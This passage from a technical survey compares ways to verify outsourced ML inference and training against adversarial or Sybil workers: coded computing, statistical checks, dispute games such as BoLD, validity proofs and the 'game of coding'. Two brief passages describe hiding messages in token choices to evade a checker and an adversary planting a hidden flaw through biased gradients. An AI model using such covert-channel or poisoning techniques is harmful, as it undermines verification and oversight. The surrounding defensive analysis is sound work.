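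Exact codes avoid rounding by working in a finite field, but the client first has to convert its data to whole numbers. With real numbers, the client can reduce rounding error by choosing better points, for example by placing the workers' points more densely towards the ends of an interval and the blocks' points among them. Polynomial decoding is then stable if every worker answers, but stragglers can leave gaps that make it unstable again.

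Berrut's rational interpolation, a formula from 1988, gives up exactness for stability. If the workers' points in increasing order are z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, with results y₀, y₁, y₂, the estimate at z is

[Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ yᵢ/(z − zᵢ)] / [Σᵢ (−1)ⁱ/(z − zᵢ)].

For workers at 0, 2, 4 and 6, the estimate at the midpoint, z = 3, gives the two nearest results a weight of ¾ each and the other two −¼ each. The absolute values of these weights add up to 2, so an error of 0.01 in every result can shift the estimate by at most 0.02. With 20 evenly spaced workers, the estimate at the midpoint can magnify errors by a factor of at most 2.8, and this factor grows only logarithmically with the number of workers. By comparison, a polynomial through 20 evenly spaced points can magnify errors several thousandfold near the ends.

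In return, the estimate is no longer exact. If the function is z², the four workers return 0, 4, 16 and 36, and the formula gives 6 at z = 3, where the true value is 9. With 20 workers between 0 and 6, it gives 8.67. The formula works with any number of results, so there is no recovery threshold, but the estimate gets worse as workers drop out.

Stability against rounding errors doesn't protect the estimate from workers that report false results. With those 20 workers, the two nearest results each have a weight of about 0.66, so a worker that reports one of them 1,000 too high raises the estimate by about 660.

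The learning-theoretic scheme of Moradi and colleagues reduces this influence by not forcing the curve through every result. A standard way to fit such a curve c is to minimise

(1/N)·Σᵢ (yᵢ − c(zᵢ))² + λ·∫ c″(z)² dz.

The first term is the average squared distance from the results, and the second penalises bends. If λ is small, the curve follows every result, including the false ones. A large λ keeps a single false result from moving the curve much, but it also flattens real variation. Choosing λ to balance these two effects gives the error bound stated earlier, which is proportional to (q/N)^(6/5) for q adversarial workers out of N.

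If q grows like the square root of N, the bound falls like N^(−3/5), so using 100 times as many workers reduces it by a factor of about 16. The bound assumes that false results stay within a limit, which the client can enforce by discarding any result outside the known range.

Differences between GPUs hardly matter for such a decoder because its own error is much larger, typically about 0.03 in the earlier test with five inputs and 20 workers. That error is small enough for an image classifier when one class scores well above the others. The decoder is poorly suited to generating text, where an error that changes a close choice between tokens also changes everything after it.

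### Statistical checks

A client that can rerun the model may not need results to match exactly. In TopLoc, the worker sends a compact summary of the model's internal values, and the client recomputes those values and tests whether they are close enough. In DiFR, the client reruns the generation with the same random seed and compares the tokens. An honest worker's tokens should differ only where two candidates score so closely that rounding changes which one is chosen, while tokens from a smaller or more heavily compressed model should differ more often.

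Both methods leave the worker's software unchanged and need no proof. But Song points out that the checker must have the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which a customer of a closed model never has. The methods also measure patterns over many values or tokens, so they give weaker evidence about any single decision.

Cankaya raises a further concern for clients that distrust the worker. When two tokens are close, a worker can choose between them to pass a hidden message and blame the choice on rounding. Statistical checks limit how much information can leak this way but can't reduce it to zero. With bit-for-bit recomputation, the worker can't blame rounding.

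### Does the incompatibility still hold?

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues listed both proofs and disputes as not supporting approximate computation. This is out of date for disputes. RepOps gives honest workers identical results without converting the model to integers, and TAO lets them keep their usual floating-point programs. However, RepOps makes workers slower, and a client that uses TAO must either trust most of a committee or accept bounds that let some attacks through.

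Rounding is still a problem for proofs about the floating-point models that most services run. Sable needs an integer version of the model, although the conversion is automatic and lowers benchmark scores only slightly. Song's system checks the original computation but can miss a change to a single token, and approximate GKR is still far from practical for deep networks. A smart contract that pays out on a model's answer can avoid the problem if its terms specify the integer version.

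## What a hostile majority can do to each method

Suppose again that an attacker has registered 900 identities in a network with 100 honest machines, and all 900 report the same false answer. A client that only compares workers' results can't tell which group is correct.

### Two situations, one set of reports

No decoder can get around this. Suppose five workers do the same job and report 25, 25, 27, 27 and 27. Two situations fit these reports:

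- The answer is 25, the first two workers are honest, and the other three have agreed to report 27.
- The answer is 27, the last three workers are honest, and the first two have agreed to report 25.

The client receives the same reports in both situations, so any fixed rule for turning reports into an answer gives the same result in both and is wrong in at least one. A majority vote returns 27, which is wrong in the first situation. A rule that favoured the smaller group would be wrong in the second, where only two of the five workers lie. A client that chooses at random is still wrong at least half the time in at least one of the situations.

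The adversaries only have to give consistent replies. In the running example, they could all run the same smaller model with the same settings. Their replies would then match apart from ordinary rounding differences, just as honest replies would if the client had ordered the smaller model.

The Lagrange code in the earlier example failed for the same reason, even though only two of its five workers lied. Two of the three honest results fitted the true and the false quadratic equally well.

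A client that uses a majority vote or an error-correcting decoder doesn't notice the attack, because the false answer is well supported and the honest workers look like outliers. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) points out that the client may also be unable to certify an honest majority beforehand when workers are anonymous and change from job to job. A client that requires close agreement does notice the conflict, but the adversary can then make it reject everything, as Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note.

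### Choosing from a list

The argument above assumes that the decoder sees only the reports. The client also knows the function and the inputs, which rule out one of the two situations. The client lacks the computing power to work out the whole answer, but doing a small part of the computation may be enough to tell which situation is the real one.

A list decoder returns every answer that enough workers support. If the client knows that at least two of the five workers are honest, its list contains 25 and 27. In the larger network, the attacker can put 100 identities behind each of nine false answers, which gives a list of ten. The correct answer is on the list, but the client needs information from a source other than the reports to identify it.

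In the Lagrange example with two liars, the five results were 49, 81, 121, 175 and 237. Seven quadratics each pass through at least three of these results. Their values at z = 0, which corresponds to the first block, are −15, 9, 15, 21, 25, 33 and 45. The client can compute the first block's correct result itself, 3² = 9, and so rule out every quadratic except the true one.

Soleymani, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *List-Decodable Coded Computing*, turned this into a general scheme. Each worker evaluates the function at m points instead of one, and the decoder treats these m results as a single symbol. It narrows the possible polynomials down to a small family, and the client picks the right one with at most s − 1 evaluations of its own, where s is a setting of the decoder. The decoder can handle a share of wrong symbols of up to

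s/(s + 1) · (1 − mR/(m − s + 1)),

where R is the code's rate, the number of values that determine the polynomial divided by the number the workers compute. With m = 100, s = 10 and R = 0.3, this comes to 61%, compared with 35% for ordinary decoding. The scheme can therefore survive a hostile majority. The client does at most nine evaluations, while each worker does 100.

For large m, the client needs about one extra worker for each adversarial worker, instead of two. Applying a quadratic function to 100 blocks with 40% of the workers adversarial takes about 332 workers under this scheme, compared with 995 for the ordinary Lagrange code. The client can choose its evaluation points after seeing the results, which guarantees a unique answer, or pick them at random in advance and compute the values there while it waits. Random points occasionally fail to single out one polynomial, but the client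 can detect this. These guarantees hold only if the number of wrong results is within the decoder's limit.

The function still has to be a low-degree polynomial. The client also still has to run it a few times, and a phone can't run a 32-billion-parameter model even once.

For matrix products, Freivalds' check is a source of outside information that takes less computation. Hofmeister, Bitar and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound*, group workers by speed and apply the check to each group's decoded result. If a group fails, the client checks its workers one by one and discards the wrong results. An adversarial worker then does no more damage than a straggler, and however many workers lie, the client accepts a wrong product only with a small probability. To keep the checks fast, the client has to hide some of the numbers it used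 to encode the task. If the workers learn them, the client can still protect itself, but with more computation.

With such a check, soundness no longer depends on how many workers are honest, but liveness still does, because the decoder needs enough correct results to reconstruct the product. If decoding requires 199 results and only 100 workers are honest, the client can identify every incorrect result but can still fail to recover the product.

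### One honest checker

In optimistic verification, a single honest checker can be enough, because the dispute game lets an honest party win against any number of opponents. The method assumes that, for every answer, either the worker is honest or at least one honest checker objects in time. Conway and colleagues call this the AnyTrust assumption, a term they take from Arbitrum.

They express the advantage over majority voting as a probability. If each of m checkers is malicious with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are malicious with probability pᵐ. The chance of having at least one honest checker is therefore

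1 − pᵐ,

which gives the 99.9% mentioned earlier for p = 0.5 and m = 10. A strict majority of the ten is honest only 38% of the time.

The formula relies heavily on the checkers being independent. An attacker who controls one of two supposedly separate checkers may well control the other, and in an open network the attacker can also raise p by registering more identities.

| Who the ten checkers are | Chance that at least one is honest |
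|---|---|
| ten separate operators, each malicious with probability 0.5 | 99.9% |
| two such operators with five identities each | 75% |
| one such operator with ten identities | 50% |
| ten drawn at random from the network with 900 fake identities | 65% |

Shared faults have a similar effect. If there is a 1% chance that a bug in common software disables every checker, adding checkers cannot raise the probability that at least one honest checker works above 99%. If a system draws new checkers for each job, even the original 99.9% leaves about one job in 1,000 with no honest checker. An attacker that can see which checkers were drawn can wait for such a job and cheat only then.

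Fake identities do much less harm when anyone may file a challenge, because no number of silent ones can stop an honest outsider from doing so. They become dangerous when the system assigns a fixed number of checkers to each job, because they take places that honest checkers could have had.

An honest checker also needs the model and the input, and it has to do the checking, which the verifier's dilemma discourages. Conway and colleagues assume that every checker can always reach the contract and that the worker doesn't withhold the input, which rules out the attack described earlier. A checker can't easily prove to a contract that data are missing, because the worker can publish them as soon as someone complains.

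An attacker can also bribe checkers to stay silent. In the earlier example, a checker earned $5 for catching a false answer. If the false answer is worth $10,000 to the attacker, it can offer ten checkers $100 each and still keep $9,000. Letting anyone object also helps here, because the attacker can't bribe checkers it doesn't know about. Attention challenges work only with registered checkers, so they give the attacker a list of checkers to bribe.

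### Delay by hostile challengers

Hostile checkers can't get a correct answer rejected if someone defends it properly, but they can hold it up by starting disputes they are bound to lose. Conway and colleagues put the longest possible wait at

Tₑ + (m − 1)·T_d,

where Tₑ is the time needed to run the program and T_d is the longest a dispute can last. With nine hostile checkers out of ten and disputes of 20 minutes, the delay is about three hours. With disputes of a week each, it is nine weeks. The attacker can also increase m. If all 900 fake identities start a dispute one after another, even 20-minute disputes add up to more than 12 days, although each costs the attacker a deposit.

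*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse version of this problem in Arbitrum's original protocol, where each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. An attacker with N deposits could put one behind a false claim and the other N − 1 behind the correct one. The false claimant would then dispute with its own accomplices first, and each accomplice would lose on purpose, as slowly as possible. Since a dispute can use up both parties' clocks, the attack lasts about 2N challenge periods, no matter how many honest parties are waiting. At 6.4 days per period, ten deposits cause a delay of about four months.

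Running all the disputes at once avoids the delay but costs the honest side more. In the original protocol, a party could back the correct claim and still lose a dispute, so honest parties could not rely on each other and each had to put down its own deposit. Ten honest parties facing ten attackers would have to make ten deposits and fight 100 disputes. Arbitrum let only a fixed list of well-known parties take part.

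BoLD, which according to Arbitrum went live on its two main networks on 12 February 2025, removes the need for such a list. Each party commits to the whole history of the computation, using a Merkle root over all the intermediate states, instead of only to the final state. A party can then feasibly produce only one correct set of hashes for any stretch of the computation, so everyone who defends the correct history makes the same moves. If one defender disappears or turns out to be working with the attacker, another can continue from the same point. The correct claim needs only one deposit at the start, and the disputes can run in parallel.

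As a result, the limit of about two weeks mentioned earlier holds however many attackers take part, as long as one honest party has enough money and the base blockchain eventually processes every message.

### What the time limit costs

On a rollup, one dispute delays everybody's withdrawals, so Arbitrum bases the deposit on how much that delay could cost. In October 2024, its main network held about $3.4 billion. At 5% interest a year, delaying all of it by an extra week would cost about $3.3 million. Arbitrum recommended a deposit of 3,600 ether for posting a claim, about $9 million at the prices it used. The later stages of a dispute, which narrow the disagreement further, require additional deposits of 555 ether and then 79 ether.

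Each of these deposits is about 6.5 to 7 times the next. An attacker that places many deposits at one stage can force the defenders to place as many at the next, so the defenders' deposits have to be smaller than the attacker's. Arbitrum calculates that, including gas costs, attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a deposit of a million ether, or $2.56 billion, to open a challenge.

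An attacker willing to lose $100 million could therefore force the defenders to put up about $15 million. The defenders get their deposits back if they win, but they need the money during the dispute, so the one honest checker also has to be rich or able to raise money quickly. Arbitrum provides contracts that let strangers pool money without trusting each other.

The same reasoning gives a much smaller deposit for a single machine learning job. Delaying a $10,000 payment for a week costs about $9.60 in interest, so a $10 deposit from the challenger covers that cost. That deposit is not enough if a smart contract or another person needs the answer by a deadline.

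*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) makes the opposite trade-off, requiring only a constant amount of capital from the honest party but taking slowly more time as the number of attackers grows. The honest party starts with a few disputes and uses the rewards from winning them to fund more in the next round. If the number of disputes starts at one and doubles each round, the party can defeat 1,023 challengers in ten rounds (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512).

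### Silencing a challenger

Hostile workers can also win a dispute by keeping the honest party's messages off the blockchain. The earlier bribe calculation covered a single message, but a dispute can take dozens. In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025) analyse this censorship as a contest between a defender with budget D and an attacker with budget A. The defender has to get N messages into T blocks, with at most one per block. In each block the defender offers a fee, and the attacker can keep the message out by paying the block's builder at least as much.

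The defender's best strategy is to offer D/N every time. The attacker can let N − 1 messages through but must block the defender in the other T − N + 1 blocks. The attacker therefore wins exactly when

A ≥ (T − N + 1)·D/N.

For Arbitrum, Berger and colleagues use a week of about 50,000 blocks, 60 messages and $10 billion at stake, which means the defender needs about $12 million. They estimate that around 2% of Ethereum's block proposers use default software that includes the messages with the highest fees. To keep a message out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the block with its own transactions, at about 60 times the usual price. This lowers the amount the defender needs to about $5.6 million. If 20 builders could each put a message into a block, as in one proposed change to Ethereum, the defender would need less than $1 million.

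The next table applies the basic formula to a reply worth $10,000. The seven-message row is for the fast version of bisection described earlier, and the 47-message row is for the plain version. In both, the challenger sends one message per round.

| Challenger's messages | Budget needed, ten-minute window | Budget needed, one-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $1.39 |
| 7 | $1,591 | $9.73 |
| 47 | $117,500 | $65.70 |

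A ten-minute window has only 50 blocks, so a challenger that must send 47 messages loses if the attacker keeps it out of four blocks. Defending the reply would cost more than the reply is worth. The number of messages matters much less with a one-day window. A system with short windows therefore needs a dispute game with very few rounds, unless it times the rest of the dispute separately.

The model assumes the attacker sees each offer before responding, which favours the attacker. It leaves out attackers that start several disputes at once and the base fee, which Ethereum raises when blocks are full.

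### When every hired worker lies

Verde requires at least one of the workers the client hires to be honest. Arun and colleagues state that if all of them are dishonest, the client accepts a wrong answer.

If the workers agree on a wrong answer, no dispute starts. If they give different wrong answers, the judge correctly convicts all but one of them and accepts the remaining worker's answer. Seeing cheats exposed may then make the client more confident in the wrong result.

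In the network with 900 fake identities, a client that hires two workers at random gets two adversarial ones 81% of the time. It would have to hire 43 to bring the risk of getting only adversarial workers below 1%. At an eighth of a cent each, 43 workers cost about 5.5 cents, not counting the slowdown from RepOps, which is nearly as much as Sable's 6.4-cent proof. Refereed delegation is therefore much cheaper than a proof only if a large share of the available workers is honest, or if the client knows something about the workers it hires.

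Arun and colleagues therefore say that a real deployment needs a large pool of workers that are unlikely to collude or fail together. Two workers who rent machines in the same data centre may look independent to the client, but a single intruder there could corrupt both.

Some optimistic schemes need more than one honest party. TAO's tighter check needs an honest majority on its committee, and EigenAI needs honest parties to hold two thirds of the verifiers' deposits. A hostile majority can approve a wrong answer in either case.

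### When no proof arrives

Adversarial workers can't make the verifier in a sound proof system accept a wrong answer, however many of them there are, so their best option is to withhold the proof.

A client that picks workers at random from this network tries nine adversarial workers on average before it reaches an honest one. In the running example, proving, downloading and checking take a little over two minutes. If the client gives each worker three minutes before moving on, it loses 27 minutes on average. Asking ten workers at once gives it a 65% chance of reaching at least one honest worker, but it may have to pay for several proofs of the same reply.

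Punishing every refusal would be unfair, because an honest worker sometimes has to give up. Sable's integer version of a model is undefined for inputs that push an intermediate value outside its permitted range. Solberg notes that with an open model, the client can run the integer version and confirm the failure. A client without the hardware to do this can't tell an honest failure from a false claim of one.

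Adversarial workers can also waste the client's time with bad proofs. Sable's checker checks the statement and the commitments first, so it rejects malformed proofs early. But rejecting a proof that fails only at the last opened position takes as long as accepting a valid one, about 19 seconds in the running example. An attacker could make one valid proof, withhold it, and send the client copies with an error in the last opening. If each of 900 identities sent one copy, a client on a 50-megabit connection would spend more than ten hours downloading and checking them.

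The client can easily prevent this attack by accepting proofs only from workers it has hired for the job, one at a time. An open system can require a deposit with each proof and keep the deposit if the proof is bad. On a blockchain, the sender already pays for the contract's computation.

The hardware requirements of proving also affect liveness, because they limit how many workers can produce proofs. Sable needed up to 188 gigabytes of main memory in Solberg's tests. If only five of the 100 honest machines have that much, an attacker can stop all proofs by bribing or disabling those five, even though 95 honest workers remain. The attacker's own identities don't need the hardware, because they only have to refuse to produce proofs.

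Censorship does less damage to a proof than to a challenge. A worker can send the proof in one message and, if the client sets no deadline, keep resubmitting it until a block includes it. To keep delaying the proof, the attacker has to outbid the worker in every block, and the correct answer goes through once the attacker stops paying. With optimistic verification, the attacker only has to keep challenges out until the challenge window closes, after which the wrong answer is final.

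### How much honesty each method needs

The table assumes that the cryptography holds. A method fails silently if the client accepts a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. K is the number of data blocks and d is the degree of the function.

| Method | Honest participation for soundness | Honest participation for liveness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | more honest than adversarial workers | the same | silently |
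| Lagrange code | more than (K − 1)d more honest than adversarial workers | the same | silently, or no answer if the client insists that all results fit |
| List decoding with the client's own evaluations | about Kd honest workers | the same | no answer if the evaluations don't single out one result, possibly silently beyond the decoder's error limit |
| Coded matrix product with Freivalds' check | none | enough honest workers to reach the recovery threshold | no answer |
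| opML | one honest checker with the data, a deposit and access to the blockchain | one honest worker that posts the answer and defends it | silently if nobody objects in time, late if hostile checkers object |
| BoLD | the same as opML, with enough money to match the attack | one honest party with enough money | silently if nobody objects in time, late by at most about two weeks |
| Verde | one honest worker among those hired | the same | silently |
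| TAO's tighter check | an honest majority on the committee | the same, once a dispute reaches the committee | silently |
| Validity proof | none | one honest worker that can make the proof | late or no answer |

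## Adversaries who want to be paid: the game of coding

A client that sees only the workers' reports can't tell an honest minority from a hostile majority, but it can decide whom to pay. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues propose that the client pay all its workers if their reports agree closely enough, and otherwise pay nobody. An adversary that wants the money or wants to influence the answer then has to keep its false report near the honest ones, because a rejected report earns nothing and has no influence. They call this contest between client and adversary the game of coding.

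### The rules

The client wants a number u, such as a model's forecast of a price. Each honest worker reports u plus an error between −Δ and Δ from rounding, random sampling and other approximations. In the worked examples, every error in this range is equally likely. The adversary knows u exactly and can add any error. The client knows Δ but not which workers are honest.

The game has three steps:

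1. The client announces a threshold η, which is at least 2.
2. The adversary sees η and decides how to choose its errors.
3. The client accepts the reports if the largest minus the smallest is at most ηΔ. Its estimate is then the midpoint of these two reports.

Two honest workers can differ by up to 2Δ, so a threshold below that would sometimes reject honest work. In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits first. This order suits a smart contract because anyone can read the contract's rules before taking part.

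The adversary doesn't see the honest worker's error, so it can't be sure that a report far from the true value will pass. Suppose u is 25, Δ is 1 and η is 2. An adversary that reports 26 always passes, because the honest report lies between 24 and 26, and the midpoint is then off by at most 1. If it reports 27, it passes only half the time, when the honest report is 25 or more, but the midpoint is then off by 1 to 1.5.

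Each side's payoff depends on two quantities, the probability of acceptance and the mean squared error of the accepted estimates. Both sides want a high probability of acceptance, but the adversary wants a large error and the client wants a small one. The general results assume almost nothing else about the payoffs.

### A curve that doesn't depend on motives

For each threshold η, let c_η(α) be the largest mean squared error that an adversary can cause while being accepted with probability at least α. A rational adversary always chooses a point on this curve, whatever its payoff, because at any point below the curve it could cause more error without lowering its probability of acceptance.

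The client can therefore compute the curves without knowing anyone's motives. It then finds the point the adversary would choose on each curve and picks the threshold whose point is best for the client. This reduces a search over every possible distribution of errors to a search over two numbers, α and η.

With one honest worker and Δ = 1, the adversary's best strategy is usually to add or subtract a fixed amount z, with the sign chosen at random. A positive shift passes if the honest error is at least z − η, which has probability α = (η + 1 − z)/2. Averaging the squared error of the midpoint over these cases gives

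c_η(α) = (η + 2)²/4 − (3/2)(η + 2)α + (7/3)α².

This formula holds for every α when η is at least 2.67. At stricter thresholds, an adversary that wants to pass almost every time does slightly better by choosing randomly between two shift sizes. The general theorem also covers this case.

### What the client gives up for liveness

In the tutorial's first example, the adversary's payoff is log(error) + ¾ log(acceptance), where "error" means the mean squared error. The client's payoff is 25 times the acceptance probability minus the error. For thresholds up to about 8.8, the adversary's best point on the curve is

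- acceptance = 0.0922(η + 2)
- error = 0.1315(η + 2)²

The client's payoff is therefore 2.305(η + 2) − 0.1315(η + 2)², which peaks near η = 6.76. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.25 and found that 6.75 was best.

| | Acceptance | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, η = 2 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 1.45 | 7.2 |
| Best threshold, η = 6.75 | 0.807 | 10.07 | 3.17 | 10.1 |
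| One worker known to be honest | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 24.7 |

An honest worker's error has a variance of 1/3. The mean squared error of accepted estimates is about 6 times this value under the strict rule and about 30 times under the best threshold, η = 6.75. At that threshold, the adversary shifts its report by about 6.1, so every accepted estimate is off by between 2.8 and 3.6, while an honest report is never off by more than 1. However, the client gets an answer 81% of the time, compared with 37% under the strict rule.

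Acceptance rises because a looser limit leaves the adversary less to gain by exceeding it. At η = 2, a shift that is certain to pass causes an error of 1/3, and the adversary can raise this sixfold by risking rejection. At η = 6.75, a shift that is certain to pass causes an error of 8.35, and risking rejection raises the error by only a fifth.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the client values an answer. If the 25 in the client's payoff were 10, the strict rule would be best.

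The third example has no useful equilibrium. The adversary's payoff is log(error) + ¼ log(acceptance + 0.3), and the client's is acceptance minus error. The client's best threshold is 2, at which it accepts nothing. (The tutorial gives the error as 4, which is the limit as acceptance approaches zero.) A threshold above about 5.2 would make the adversary want to pass some of the time, but the errors would be too large for the client.

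Without the 0.3, as in the first example, the adversary's payoff falls to minus infinity as the probability of acceptance approaches zero, so the adversary would never choose certain rejection. That example therefore assumes some liveness from the start, and the equilibrium determines only how much.

### Fake identities and extra honest workers

In an earlier paper on Sybil attacks, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues study the case of one honest worker and any number of adversarial ones. They prove that extra identities change neither the best threshold nor the payoff either side can secure.

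This is because only the largest and smallest reports affect the outcome. Suppose the true value is 25, the honest worker reports 25.3, and one adversarial identity reports 31. With Δ = 1 and η = 6.75, the client accepts and estimates 28.15. A second adversarial identity that reports 28 changes nothing. If it reports 24.5 instead, the estimate falls to 27.75, closer to the truth, and the wider spread makes rejection more likely. The adversary does at least as well if all its identities repeat its most extreme report, which has the same effect as a single identity reporting it.

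Other ways of combining reports lack this property. If the client took the mean or the median, 900 identities reporting 31 would move the estimate almost to 31.

The theorem covers influence over the answer but not the number of payments. *VISTA*, the later paper on training, pays every participant when the reports pass. Paying 900 identities an eighth of a cent each would come to about $1.13 per job. Splitting a fixed fee would cap the client's bill but also shrink the honest worker's share to almost nothing.

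Adding honest workers can make the client worse off. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note this for a client that sets η on the assumption that only one worker is honest, while the adversary knows the true number. The tutorial's second example shows how it can happen. There the adversary's payoff is log(error) + ¼ log(acceptance), the client's is acceptance divided by the square root of the error, and the best threshold is 3.75. Keeping that threshold and recalculating the adversary's best response for more honest workers gives:

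| Honest workers | Acceptance | Mean squared error | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.214 | 6.52 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 5.28 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 3.12 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.172 | 1.63 | 0.135 |

(The tutorial's formula for several honest workers leaves out a factor equal to their number, which these figures include.)

With more honest workers, the honest report furthest from the adversary's tends to be further away, so the same lie is rejected more often. This adversary cares little about acceptance and only partly scales back its lie. The client gets more accurate answers but fewer of them, and at first this leaves it worse off overall. Nobody has yet found conditions on the client's payoff that prevent this for every adversary.

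### Learning the threshold

The analysis so far assumes that the client knows the adversary's payoff, which is unrealistic. Without that knowledge, the client could try different thresholds, but it can't measure the error directly because it never learns the true answer. Instead, it can estimate α by counting how often reports pass at a given threshold, then read the error off the curve c_η(α).

The basic algorithm tries each threshold in a grid many times, then picks the one with the highest estimated payoff. In the first example, suppose the client searches between 2 and 8 and wants to come within 1 unit of the best payoff with 95% probability. To guarantee this, the algorithm must try at least 17 thresholds with about 83,500 jobs at each, or about 1.4 million jobs in total. A second version uses fewer jobs by dropping thresholds whose estimated payoffs are clearly lower than the best so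 far.

The client bears the consequences of every trial, so *Learning from Acceptance* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) counts the payoff lost on every job. Its algorithm starts with a few thresholds and adds new ones where it has explored too little. It favours thresholds whose payoff is high or still uncertain. For a payoff with a single smooth peak, as in the first example, the total loss over T jobs grows roughly like T^0.6, so running ten times as many jobs cuts the average loss per job by a factor of about 2.5. In simulations, the algorithm did better than exploring first and then settling on one threshold.

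Both methods assume a short-sighted adversary, one that maximises its payoff on the current job without considering what the client will learn from it. A patient adversary could mislead the client. Suppose it behaves during the learning phase as if it gave acceptance a weight of ¾, so that the client settles on 6.75, and then acts on its true weight of ¼. Acceptance falls to 33%, the error rises to 15.1, and the client's payoff drops from 10.1 to −7.0. Under the strict rule, the client would have had a payoff of 0.6 against the same adversary. Defending against such an adversary is an open problem.

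### From single numbers to training

Most results in machine learning are long lists of numbers. Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues extended the game to such lists in *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (February 2026). The honest worker's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius Δ. The client accepts two reports if they are at most ηΔ apart, and takes their midpoint. They solved this game for one honest and one adversarial worker, again by finding the largest possible error for each acceptance rate. The case of more than two workers is still open.

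*VISTA*, from May 2026, applies the two-worker result to training. In each round the workers report a gradient, and the client updates the model only if it accepts the reports. Early in training the true gradient is large, so a rough estimate still points in a useful direction, and a loose threshold allows more updates. Near the end the gradient is small, and the adversary's error can overwhelm it. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues therefore choose η in each round to keep the expected error proportional to the squared size of the gradient. Once η reaches its minimum of 2, they shrink the learning rate instead.

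Training then provably converges at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Over T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most of order ln T/√T. The proof assumes that the client knows the size of the current gradient. In the experiments, the client estimates it from earlier accepted reports.

The largest experiments trained LeNet on handwritten digits and ResNet-18 on small photographs for 5,000 rounds, with one honest and one adversarial worker simulated on a single GPU. With loose fixed thresholds, training progressed quickly at first and then stalled, while with strict ones it started slowly and improved more later. VISTA reached a lower training loss than any of the fixed thresholds. A test on a simple function of one variable showed the same pattern with ten workers, up to nine of them adversarial.

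The adversaries in these experiments care very little about being paid. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues set the weight on acceptance to 0.0003 for LeNet and 0.00001 for ResNet-18 so that the threshold would involve a real trade-off. In the 11 million dimensions of ResNet-18's gradient, a random honest error is almost exactly Δ long and nearly perpendicular to the adversary's error, so the adversary can predict the distance between the two reports very accurately. With the weight of ¾ from the first example, the adversary would stay just inside the limit and pass more than 99.9% of the time even at η = 2. The error would be about the same as one honest worker's, and the client would have no reason to loosen the threshold.

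The convergence proof also requires accepted gradients to be correct on average. This holds if the adversary is short-sighted, because the errors that serve it best are symmetric. An adversary that wants to plant a hidden flaw would push the model a little in the same direction every round, and the theorem does not cover that attack.

### Errors tailored to the answer

The earlier papers assume that the adversary draws its errors from the same distribution whatever the true answer is. In July 2026, Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali removed this restriction and proved that tailoring errors to the answer does not help the adversary. Acceptance depends only on how far apart the reports are, and the error of the midpoint depends only on the workers' errors, so the true value cancels out of both. If the adversary replaces its tailored distributions with their average over all possible answers, the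 probability of acceptance and the mean squared error stay the same.

The result is theoretical and measures harm only by mean squared error. Suppose a contract pays out when a forecast exceeds 100, and the adversary shifts the estimate by 6.1, as in the first example. If the adversary picks the direction at random, a true value of 98 leads to a payout in half of the accepted cases. If it always shifts upward when the true value is just below 100, every accepted estimate in that range triggers a payout. The probability of acceptance and the mean squared error are the same in both cases.

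The theorem still requires the honest error to be independent of the true value. Floating-point rounding errors don't quite satisfy this because they grow with the size of the numbers.

### Does it meet all four requirements?

The game of coding has a "yes" in every column of the comparison table. The "yes" for low overhead is well supported, since each worker runs the job once and produces no proof. But the results so far are for plain repetition, in which every worker does the whole job. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues list more efficient codes as an open problem, so the client can't yet combine this method with the savings of Lagrange coding.

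The client gets a final answer quickly if the reports pass, but otherwise has to try again. If the acceptance rates of the first example held for every attempt, the client would need 2.7 attempts on average under the strict rule and 1.2 at η = 6.75. However, an adversary that expects another attempt has less reason to avoid rejection, and the one-shot game does not account for this.

The method supports approximate computation if the answer is a number or a list of numbers and the client knows Δ. If honest errors are twice as large as the client believes, the strict rule rejects a quarter of the jobs in which both workers are honest. If the client sets Δ too high, the adversary can get larger errors accepted. Text is harder because "yes" and "no" have no midpoint. A client could apply the method to the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token, but a small error could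 still swap the ranking of two tokens with close scores.

Resilience to an adversarial majority has two parts, and only one of them depends on the adversary's motives. If at least one hired worker is honest, its report is within Δ of the truth, and the midpoint of any accepted set is within ηΔ/2 of that report. The estimate is therefore never off by more than

(1 + η/2)Δ,

even if the adversary is a vandal. This comes to 4.4Δ at η = 6.75. If Δ is a rounding error in the sixth decimal place, most clients can ignore an error of that size. If Δ reflects random sampling, it may be too large to be useful. In either case the client gets an answer close to the correct one, whereas a validity proof shows that the answer is exactly what the agreed program produces.

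If every hired worker is adversarial, the error can be arbitrarily large, because they can all report the same false number and collect their pay.

Liveness depends entirely on the adversary wanting the reports to be accepted. The largest and smallest reports decide the outcome, so any single worker can block a job by reporting an absurd number. A majority vote among five workers would override that report. In the game of coding, the worker loses only its fee, which a competitor of the client could easily cover.

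Hiring more workers raises the chance that at least one is honest, but it also gives more workers the power to block the job. In the network with 900 fake identities, the client must hire 43 workers to be 99% sure of getting an honest one. If 1% of the identities belong to vandals, about 35% of these 43-worker jobs will include at least one vandal.

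## The cost of one job under each method, and combined designs

The cheapest safe method depends on p, the share of workers who are adversarial, so this section compares the cost of the same job at different values of p, assuming the client accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong answer. Costs are in multiples of one plain execution of the running example, which takes 1.86 seconds and costs about 0.13 cents.

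### Counting executions

At Sable's overhead, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the job. The client therefore pays for 42 to 51 units, including one for the job itself, and for 51 in the running example. These totals are the same for every p.

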